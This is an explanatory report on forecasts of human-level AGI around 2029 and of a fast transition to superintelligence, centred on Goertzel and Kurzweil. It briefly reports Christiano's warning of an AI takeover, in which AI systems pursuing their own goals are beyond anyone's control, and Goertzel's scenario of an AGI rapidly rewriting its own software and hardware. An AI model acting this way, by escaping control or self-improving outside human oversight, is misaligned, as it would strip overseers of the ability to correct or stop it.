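# Forecasts of human-level AGI by about 2029 and the argument for a fast transition to superintelligence

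## What do human-level AGI and superintelligence mean, and what does a forecast of them claim?

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who heads the AI company SingularityNET, forecast both at a conference in Panama City on 1 March 2024. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* (2024) reported that he thought human-level AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 but could come as early as 2027. Once it arrived, he said, "within a few years you could get a radically superhuman AGI", unless the first AGI held back its own development out of conservatism.

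These are two forecasts, one of when human-level AGI will arrive and one of how long superintelligence will take to follow, and a person can accept either without the other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil shares Goertzel's date of 2029 for human-level AI but expects massively superhuman AI in 2045, according to Goertzel in TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*. Goertzel expects it more than a decade sooner.

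The earliest known use of the term AGI is in a paper about future wars, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997). He used it for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation, whether or not they are conscious. The phrase went unnoticed. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Kurzweil was using the term "strong AI" at the time, but philosophers already used that for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind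 really has one. The preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) described the new field as focused on engineering general intelligence "in the short term", so the name was associated with an expectation of early success from the start.

### Definitions of human-level AGI

Goertzel sets a high standard for human-level AGI. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), an essay he co-wrote, describes a "self-understanding, human-level AGI" that has all the forms of intelligence humans possess, competes with the best human intellects, and understands its own design well enough to improve it. According to the essay, a machine just clever enough to be a general household servant might deserve the name AGI, but it could not do AI research, so progress would still depend on the depth and speed of human thought. For Loosemore and Goertzel, the important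 event is the day a qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

The largest surveys of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, use two other milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation can be fully automated. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the respondents' median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Some of this gap probably reflects how people respond to the wording of a question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is doubtful because the second milestone, as AI Futures Project's *AI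 Futures Model* (2025) gives it, is that all occupations become "fully automatable", which concerns what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them.

The meaning of HLMI has also changed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), used it for a machine that matches an ordinary person's performance in most professions, which is far easier than doing so in every task. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified what "most" meant.

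More recent definitions leave out physical work and add numerical thresholds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of specialists and skilled forecasters. Under this definition, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

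The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the word AGI and tracks a series of narrower milestones. Its counterpart to AGI is top-expert-dominating AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test is a thought experiment about whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A much earlier milestone is the Automated Coder, which the group's current definition, from August 2026, describes as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

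Suppose a laboratory has a system that does all of its coding. The system cannot argue a legal case or plan a school curriculum, and it is bad at judging which experiments are worth running.

| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | Range of work | Does the coding system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company's software engineers | Coding | Yes |
| Self-understanding, human-level AGI | The best human intellects | All forms of human intelligence, including AI research | No |
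| HLMI | Human workers, at lower cost | Every task, physical ones included | No |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation | No |
| Expert panel's AGI | 90th-percentile professionals, at no more than five times the cost | Every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No |

Suppose the same system also had excellent judgement about experiments. It would still fail the bottom five rows, because it could not do the lawyer's job or the teacher's. But it could do AI research, the only ability that Loosemore and Goertzel's argument for rapid self-improvement requires. Their definition requires both breadth and research skill, which may not arrive together. If research skill comes first, AI could speed up its own development well before it meets anyone's definition of AGI, and some of the progress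 from AGI to superintelligence that forecasts describe would happen before AGI is reached.

Loose definitions of AGI already cause trouble. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. A prediction of "AGI by 2029" could therefore count as fulfilled in 2026 under one definition and remain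 unfulfilled for decades under another.

### Superintelligence, takeoff and the intelligence explosion

The usual definition of superintelligence, which Müller and Bostrom take from Nick Bostrom's earlier philosophical work, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human thinking ability in nearly every field that matters. Goertzel, in the talk that Live Science covered, defines it more loosely as an AI with the cognitive and computing power of all human civilisation combined. These definitions set different standards, because a machine could outperform every specialist in their own speciality and still get less done than billions of people working together.

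"Greatly exceeds" is vague. The AI Futures Project tries to define it more precisely by saying that a superintelligence is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above a median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Loosemore and Goertzel instead consider AI that makes discoveries at 100 or 1,000 times the human rate. At 1,000 times, a machine could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They admit that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range, so these multiples are illustrations.

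Takeoff is the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff is a short one, but a figure such as "three years" means little unless the forecaster names the milestones that start and end the period. Müller and Bostrom started it at their weak form of HLMI and treated two years as fast. The AI Futures Project often starts it at the Automated Coder, which comes earlier than top-expert-dominating AI, so the same course of events looks slower.

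An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI systems designing better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. In a passage that Loosemore and Goertzel reproduce, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

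Good starts with a machine that already beats every human at everything, including machine design, while Goertzel starts with one that has only reached human level and so has to explain how it would become the machine Good describes. Good's statement also doesn't specify how fast intelligence would grow. Loosemore and Goertzel would call even a century-long climb to 1,000 times the human level "an explosion of sorts", so a person can believe in an intelligence explosion and still expect a slow takeoff.

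### How to read a forecast

A single date is the least informative kind of forecast, because it comes without a probability. The AI company Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6% and expresses a wish for a more precise prediction. Goertzel calls 2029 or 2030 the most likely years but doesn't say how likely they are. The summary of his interview in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Ben Goertzel on "Superintelligence"* (2024) makes the stronger claim that human-level AGI will arrive "by 2029".

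The alternative is a median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance. In the invented forecast below, the two are four years apart.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 5% | 43% |
| 2032 | 4% | 47% |
| 2033 | 3% | 50% |
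| Later, at no more than 3% in any year, or never | 50% | |

The mode is 2029 and the median is 2033. This forecaster can call 2029 the most likely year while also giving a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of it. Forecasts of AGI tend to be skewed this way because it can come only a few years sooner than expected but many decades later. The long tail raises the mean more than the median. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081, even with "never" answers excluded.

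Newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast, its most likely year, with the median. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by members of the AI Futures Project, is built around a year that they thought especially likely, but their medians were later. When the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later gave a new median, the Washington Post compared it with the old mode, which made his forecast seem to have moved later by more than it had. The group replied in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the comparison was wrong, but acknowledged that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

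Many forecasts are also conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with, for example, no government slowing it down. If the invented table carried that condition, and its author saw a 20% chance that something would delay AGI beyond 2029, the overall chance of AGI by the end of 2029 would be 0.8 × 30%, or 24%.

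The expert panel's forecast has a different condition, that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's conditional probabilities for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the unconditional median is around 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine medians of separate answers.

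Subtracting the median date for AGI from the median date for superintelligence does not give the median length of takeoff. A forecaster might consider three scenarios equally likely: AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029, AGI in 2032 and superintelligence in 2045, or AGI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2041. The median dates are 2032 for AGI and 2041 for superintelligence, nine years apart, but the median gap is one year because two of the three scenarios have a one-year gap. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem by asking how likely superintelligence would be within two years, and within thirty years, once HLMI exists.

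## Why do Goertzel and Kurzweil put human-level AI at about 2029?

Kurzweil made his 2029 forecast in 1999, and Goertzel cites him in support of a similar date. Kurzweil based the forecast on a graph of how much computation a dollar buys. Goertzel relies on the same graph, the recent progress of language models, and his confidence in an AI system he is building.

### Kurzweil's calculation

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can and would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince human judges in conversation that it is a person. By his account in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), people at a Stanford conference agreed that this would happen but expected it to take a hundred years on average, and nobody expected it within thirty. He kept the date in his 2005 book *The Singularity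 Is Near*. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006) reports a talk in which he promised AI that could pass the Turing test within a quarter of a century. In June 2024 he told Science Friday that he was keeping to 2029, though AI would probably get there sooner.

By his figures, one inflation-adjusted dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys 135 billion on the latest machine in his graph. He calls this a 75-quadrillion-fold gain in 81 years, and points out that the pace held while engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. A gain of that size is about 56 doublings, or one every 17 months. The figures don't quite agree, because going from 0.000007 to 135 billion is only a 19-quadrillion-fold gain, or 54 doublings of 18 months each. A 75-quadrillion-fold gain would put the latest machine at about 525 billion calculations per second per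 dollar.

To get a date from the graph, Kurzweil also needs an estimate of how much computation a brain does. His 2005 book put all living human brains together at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). That is 10¹⁶ per brain if the world's population is rounded up to ten billion. In the 2024 interview he said that matching a human takes about a trillion (10¹²), ten thousand times less. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his graph, in which case a $1,000 computer would do 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

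Suppose that the latest figure on the graph is for 2020, 81 years after 1939. A $1,000 computer then matches a brain in the year

2020 + d × log₂(B / C),

where d is the doubling time in years, B is the brain's computation and C is what $1,000 bought in 2020. If B is 10¹⁶ and a dollar bought 135 billion, this gives 2020 + 1.5 × 6.2, or 2029. Other combinations of his figures give earlier dates.

| Brain's computation, per second | Date if a dollar bought 135 billion | Date if a dollar bought 525 billion |
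|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (2005 book) | 2029 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ (a trillion per dollar) | 2024 | 2021 |
| 10¹² (2024 interview, taken literally) | 2009 | 2007 |

Each tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by about five years, and the price of hardware matters just as much. At 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, hardware that matched Kurzweil's estimate cost about $74,000 in 2020, which any AI laboratory could have paid. No laboratory had human-level AI in 2020, so if his estimate is right, they lacked the software.

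The 2045 date for the singularity comes from a similar calculation in the 2005 book. Kurzweil expected that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new hardware would do 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all living human brains combined. He didn't think this change was profound enough to count as a singularity. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence.

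AI Impacts found no clear reason to set the threshold at a billion times humanity instead of, say, equality with it. The calculation also conflicts with Kurzweil's graph. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, which would have to occur about every five months to fit between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At one every 17 months, they would take 43 years and end in the 2070s. Kurzweil told Science Friday that his graph shows "an absolutely straight line", which on its logarithmic scale means that the doubling time has stayed constant. If it stays constant until 2045, that year's new hardware will match humanity a few hundred times over, not a billion times.

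### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil accepts that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". Calculations per second measure how much arithmetic a machine can do, but they don't show which arithmetic would amount to understanding a sentence or planning a journey. In 2005 he expected researchers to find this out by studying the brain. He wrote that brain-scanning resolution and the databases of scans and models were doubling every year, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objected that he never compared the speed of this research with the speed of hardware progress or measured it in years. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect the software by 2029 in particular.

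In a talk on the two approaches to AGI, Goertzel (2007) said that scientists did not understand higher cognition in the brain at all, and guessed that building an AGI by emulating the brain would take until about 2040. At the time, he expected computer scientists to get there sooner with their own designs.

Large language models resemble the brain only loosely, and they learn from internet text instead of brain scans. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that Kurzweil's forecast was still on track. As computers approach the brain's capacity, researchers can try many kinds of software, and he thinks some of it will come close to what the brain does.

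This links hardware to software better than brain scanning does, because it does not depend on one line of research. But the link is also less precise, because cheaper experiments make a discovery more likely without determining the year it happens. Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try. Goertzel replied that investors put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself, and that Kurzweil's curves already reflected this habit. That is a fair defence of a forecast of computer prices, for which eighty years of data exist, but nobody has comparable data for the discovery of general intelligence.

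### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014), and it goes to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Alan Turing never specified how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judges should be, so *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out rules for the bet. Three judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people. Each judge interviews each of the four for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. Neither the computer nor the people have to tell the truth about themselves.

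At least two of the three judges must then take the computer for a human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people. Suppose the computer receives ranks of 1, 2 and 3, for a median of 2, and the people's medians are 1, 3 and 4. The computer's median exceeds only one person's, so it fails even if all three judges took it for a human.

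These conditions are hard to meet. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman won publicity as the first machine to pass the Turing test, but Kurzweil said he had not won the bet. He or any member of the organising committee may call for a session before 2029 by raising the money for it. The AGI Society's list of possible tests of AGI has no Turing test result for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model of September 2026, only evidence from earlier GPT models.

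Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test and reaching AGI as the same event, but they could happen years apart. A machine might imitate a person in conversation for two hours and still be unable to run a research project. The reverse is also possible, since a machine that outperformed every scientist might fail the test by giving unconvincing answers about its childhood.

### Goertzel's dates from 2006 to 2026

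Goertzel has been giving dates for twenty years. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told a conference three years later that seven years were left, with the caveat that it was ten years only "if we really tried". In his 2007 talk he said that computer scientists could quite possibly build a powerful AGI by 2020 if someone funded a concerted effort, and that his own project might do it in five years. He did not explain how he chose 2020, and joked that it "has a nice ring to it".

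At a 2018 conference in Prague, Goertzel said seriously that human-level AI was less than ten years away. Then, in a round of guesses that participants made mostly for fun, he gave his most precise date, 8 December 2026. It is his sixtieth birthday, and he joked that he would delay human-level AI until then "just to have a great birthday party". World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* warned readers to take all these answers with a large helping of salt. As of 5 December 2026, the birthday is three days away and the serious forecast has until 2028, so neither prediction has failed yet.

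In 2020 Goertzel was much less certain. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* quotes a Forbes interview in which he expected human-level AGI in five to twenty years and superhuman AGI less than three years after that. He thought that, with reasonable funding, his own team would fairly likely need only five to seven years. By early 2024 he had narrowed the range to three to eight years. He told John Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that by AGI he meant the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". Within weeks he made the Panama City forecast of 2029 or 2030, and late that year he told TechRadar three to five years.

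Goertzel's more recent forecasts are a little earlier. The podcaster Jeff Wilser's summary of a 2025 interview gives one to three years. In January 2026, Goertzel's *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess and called AGI in 2026 possible but not probable. A few months later, he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that AGI could come in 12 to 18 months but could "easily" take 36 to 48. Yet when Shapira asked him in 2026 whether 2029 was still a good estimate, he said yes, and mentioned 2027 and 2032 as other possibilities.

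| When he spoke | Forecast in calendar years |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016, if people really tried |
| 2007 | 2020 with funding; 2012 for his own project |
| 2018 | Before the end of 2028 |
| 2020 | 2025 to 2040; 2025 to 2027 for his own project |
| March 2024 | 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Late 2024 | 2027 to 2029 |
| 2025 | 2026 to 2028 |
| January 2026 | 2027 or 2028 |
| Spring 2026 | 2027, or 2029 to 2030 |
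| 2026, to Shapira | 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 |

Goertzel's predicted date for AGI moved about twelve years later between 2006 and 2018, so he still expected it to be about as far away as before. Since then his date has stayed mostly between 2026 and 2030, and the time remaining has shrunk. His later forecasts are riskier for him because we will soon know whether they were right.

He told Shapira that his early ten-year forecasts missed because they assumed a serious effort, which governments and investors did not make until ChatGPT startled them. This may be true, but it makes those forecasts almost impossible to prove wrong, since nobody can say how much effort would have been enough. The excuse is weaker now that, by his own account, trillion-dollar companies are focusing on AGI, though he could still argue that most of the money went to the wrong designs.

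Goertzel's forecasts for his own project also tend to be earlier than his general ones, and they depend on funding. In the article with the 12-to-18-month figure, he appeals for investors and senior staff for OpenBGI, an organisation he is founding to build AGI. The figure may still be sincere, but the 2029 date he gave Shapira is probably a better guide to what he expects.

### Language models as evidence

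Goertzel thinks language models have shown how fast AI can advance, but that making them bigger will not produce AGI. He told Koetsier that transformers, the neural networks behind these models, might make up 20% of the final design. This puts him between researchers who expect larger language models to be enough and Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, who calls language models an off-ramp on the road to AGI.

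Goertzel's main objections to language models, as he put them to Shapira, are that they are poor at remembering earlier events, mostly recombine what their developers fed into them, and have no way of their own to check their reasoning against the world. Before releasing a model, developers also freeze the numbers that encode what it has learned, so it stops learning. If they kept training it on new material, it would tend to lose old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Current products work around the freezing by saving notes outside the model and feeding them back in. A brain keeps changing as it thinks, and Goertzel does not expect to reach AGI with frozen models.

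The events of 2026 support his date better than they support these objections. In January he predicted that AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems that year, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems. The AGI Society reported that in September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness. OpenAI says that an internal model generated the proposed proof and that the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematical problems.

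In 2024 Goertzel told Koetsier that language models were not good at the reliable multi-step reasoning an original scientific paper requires, and that logic-based systems would have to supply it. Systems built around language models now do this kind of reasoning in mathematics. Such rapid progress makes AGI by 2029 more believable, but it weakens the case that AGI needs the kind of system he is building. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim in the spring that ten times more training computation now improves benchmark results only about twofold.

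He partly answers this with the example of mathematics and programming, where, he told Shapira, developers run the language model in a loop with separate software that checks a proof or executes the code. Such systems are already hybrids, because conventional software provides the check against reality that the language model lacks. But adding this software is a much smaller change than the new architecture he proposes.

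### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel's remaining reason is his own design, OpenCog Hyperon, which combines several kinds of AI that researchers have mostly developed separately. Each is meant to make up for a weakness in the others. Hyperon has four main parts.

- The Atomspace is a shared store of knowledge in the form of a graph, a network of items and the links between them. It can hold facts, words, numbers and programs together, so every other part of the system can read and change the same knowledge.
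- Probabilistic Logic Networks draw conclusions from uncertain statements in the Atomspace. They are meant to provide careful reasoning in many steps.
- Evolutionary search produces new ideas. It makes many candidate solutions, keeps the best, and alters and recombines them to get the next generation.
- Neural networks, including language models, recognise patterns and supply general knowledge. Goertzel calls a language model a "knowledge oracle" that the rest of the system can consult.

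Another component determines which knowledge and goals the computer focuses on, and a programming language called MeTTa lets the parts work together. Goertzel's team is also developing neural networks that learn by a method called predictive coding, which he expects to handle continual learning better than the standard method.

An invented example shows how the parts could work together. A language model processes medical papers and records in the Atomspace that a certain drug blocks a certain enzyme, with 90% probability. It also records that blood pressure falls in 70% of patients when the enzyme is blocked and in 10% when it isn't. From these figures, the logic component calculates that the drug will work in about 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 64%, of patients. Evolutionary search then generates variations on the drug, and the logic component estimates how well each would work. The system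 stores the results in the Atomspace and can use them in its next problem. Because each step is recorded, a person or the system itself can look for the faulty step when a conclusion turns out to be wrong.

*Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (Felton, 2024) quotes a paper in which Goertzel proposed teaching Hyperon to write software. He argued that an intelligence explosion might follow once Hyperon could write code well enough to improve itself.

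In 2007 Goertzel was working on an earlier system, Novamente, which he described as perhaps 40% complete. It controlled a character in a simulated world, where his team was teaching it to play fetch and testing whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed. Clients had used parts of it for biology and language processing, but he said this work did not get to the essence of general intelligence.

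Goertzel's 2026 account of Hyperon lists many working components, including OmegaClaw, an agent that adds long-term memory and symbolic reasoning to a language model. He mentions "a string of breakthroughs" with OmegaClaw but gives no test results. He describes the infrastructure as early but scalable, and says he and his colleagues are still building the full architecture on top of it.

The argument for combining methods depends on how well they work together. Goertzel says that the big gain in intelligence comes only when all the parts work together effectively. If so, the performance of the separate parts is weak evidence of how the whole system will perform, and a forecast based on Hyperon depends largely on trusting its designer's judgement. In 2018 he already believed that researchers had the core algorithms and needed only to connect them in different ways.

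### Novella's criticism

Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, examined Goertzel's reasons in The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). He considered the argument from Kurzweil's curves and the argument from language models much the same, since both extrapolate from rapid growth. He argued that growth in one technology at one time does not establish a general rule. He noted that airliners have not become faster in fifty years and that the hydrogen economy expected twenty years ago never came.

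The comparison with airliners is a weak objection to Kurzweil's graph, which tracks one specific quantity whose trend has continued through several changes of technology. It is a stronger objection to the next step, from cheap computation to general intelligence, for which Kurzweil has no such record. Novella is also too quick to merge the argument from the graph with the argument from language models. The graph concerns hardware, while language models are evidence that useful software arrives when hardware becomes cheap enough, which Kurzweil's calculation leaves open. The two arguments are not independent, however, because language models improved partly because hardware became cheaper.

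Novella found Hyperon the most persuasive of the three reasons, since the brain also combines specialised parts. But he pointed out that nobody knows whether connecting many narrow systems would produce general intelligence or just a collection of narrow systems. Only a working system could settle this. He also noted that science does not know how sentience arises from brain activity, but this does not affect Goertzel's forecast, which is about machines' abilities, not their consciousness.

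Goertzel said in the Panama City talk that he could be wrong and that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something", as Live Science reported. Novella took this as a damning admission that the extrapolations mean very little. That seems too harsh, since a forecaster can mention a possibility while thinking it unlikely. But Goertzel has not said how likely he thinks it is, so readers can't tell how much doubt the admission should cause.

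Novella himself guessed that AGI would take 20 to 30 years, which means 2044 to 2054. He gave no calculation for this, so his guess is no better supported than the forecast he was criticising. He expected that when AGI came, it would arrive quickly and surprise people, as language models had.

### The years after human-level AI

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity 16 years later, in 2045. In between, he expects computing to keep getting cheaper and people to connect their brains to it wirelessly, so that thoughts that now require typing into a phone would appear in the mind. He told Science Friday that the singularity basically means this extension of human thought into the cloud. He also expects medicine, with the help of simulated biology, to reach a turning point between 2029 and 2035, after which each passing year would add at least a year to a person's remaining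 life expectancy, compared with about four months now.

Goertzel told Kurzweil that he was underestimating how fast progress would be after human-level AI. He told Shapira that he expected AI to be significantly above human level within six to twelve months of reaching it, and far above it one or two years later. In the first stage, the AGI rewrites its own software, which he thinks would make it 10 to 100 times more efficient on the same hardware. Over the next year or two, it adjusts chip factories to make chips better suited to AGI, for perhaps another hundredfold gain. Later it might invent a new kind of hardware. He says the first stage could take as little as a week, and he allows months only because the AGI may be cautious about altering its own mind.

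Goertzel does not expect ordinary hardware progress to do this. According to Felton, he said in the Panama City talk that a single computer would match a human brain by 2029 or 2030 and all of human society 10 to 15 years after that. Even that is faster than Kurzweil's graph implies, since going from one brain to eight billion takes 33 doublings, or nearly 50 years at the historical pace. Goertzel expects radically superhuman AI long before a computer could match all of society, so it would have to come from better software and specialised chips.

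The software and chip improvements Goertzel describes would give a combined gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times within about three years. At the rate on Kurzweil's graph, one doubling every 17 months, the same gain would take 14 to 19 years, close to the 16 years he leaves between human-level AI and the singularity. Kurzweil's slower version depends only on the long trend in computer prices continuing, while Goertzel's depends on current software and chips being as inefficient as he believes and on an AGI being a good enough engineer to fix them.

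## Who else expects human-level AI close to 2029, and how do they work out the date?

Goertzel's and Kurzweil's dates are no longer unusually early. By December 2026, several well-known forecasters gave at least a one-in-three chance that AI would beat human experts at almost everything by the end of 2027. That is a harder milestone than Kurzweil's, with an earlier date. Others who know the same evidence expect to wait until about 2040. Most of the forecasts with the earliest dates were made in November 2026, after METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

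### Company leaders and independent researchers

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, has for many years given a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2028. This median is a more specific claim than Goertzel's "most likely" 2029 or 2030, because calling a date most likely doesn't specify its probability.

In early 2026, leaders of the top AI laboratories were among the forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years, or between 2027 and 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only months away, is at the near end of that range. To make the forecast testable, Redwood Research used the description in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. That is close to the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI.

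Company leaders benefit from such forecasts because the promise of AGI attracts investors, but their recent forecasts have been more accurate than that incentive suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If the same correction held over longer periods, "one to four years" would become one to twelve years, and AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2038. However, eighteen months of forecasts is weak evidence for such a large correction.

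Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview of 16 November, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He did not give a median, but if the chance stayed at one in three in each following year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in the summer of 2028.

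A week earlier, Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (reported by Wells, 2026, in *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and nobody could stop them. This forecast is about control, so it doesn't directly give a date for AGI. But AI could hardly take over without being extremely capable, so Christiano must think there is a substantial chance of such AI before the end of 2029.

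Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. His date depends on AI becoming very good at one job, machine-learning research. He argues that such AI would make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the result would be generally capable AI.

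### How the AI Futures Project dates the Automated Coder

Christiano's and Patel's numbers are judgements that nobody else can recalculate. The AI Futures Project publishes its model and inputs, so outsiders can see which assumptions produce the date. It first forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, which is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Since August 2026 it has used three methods to do this. In each, it picks a quantity that rises as AI improves, estimates the value that quantity will have when the Automated Coder exists, and extrapolates to find when it will reach that value.

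The oldest method uses time horizons. METR gives AI systems software tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon, which requires more reliability. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo first thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered his estimate to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

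Suppose, for illustration, that today's best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour. Reaching a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take 11 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, the Automated Coder arrives in 44 months. If it doubles every five and a half months, his earlier estimate, the Automated Coder arrives in about 60 months. Requiring a horizon of three working years instead of one adds about six months at the faster rate.

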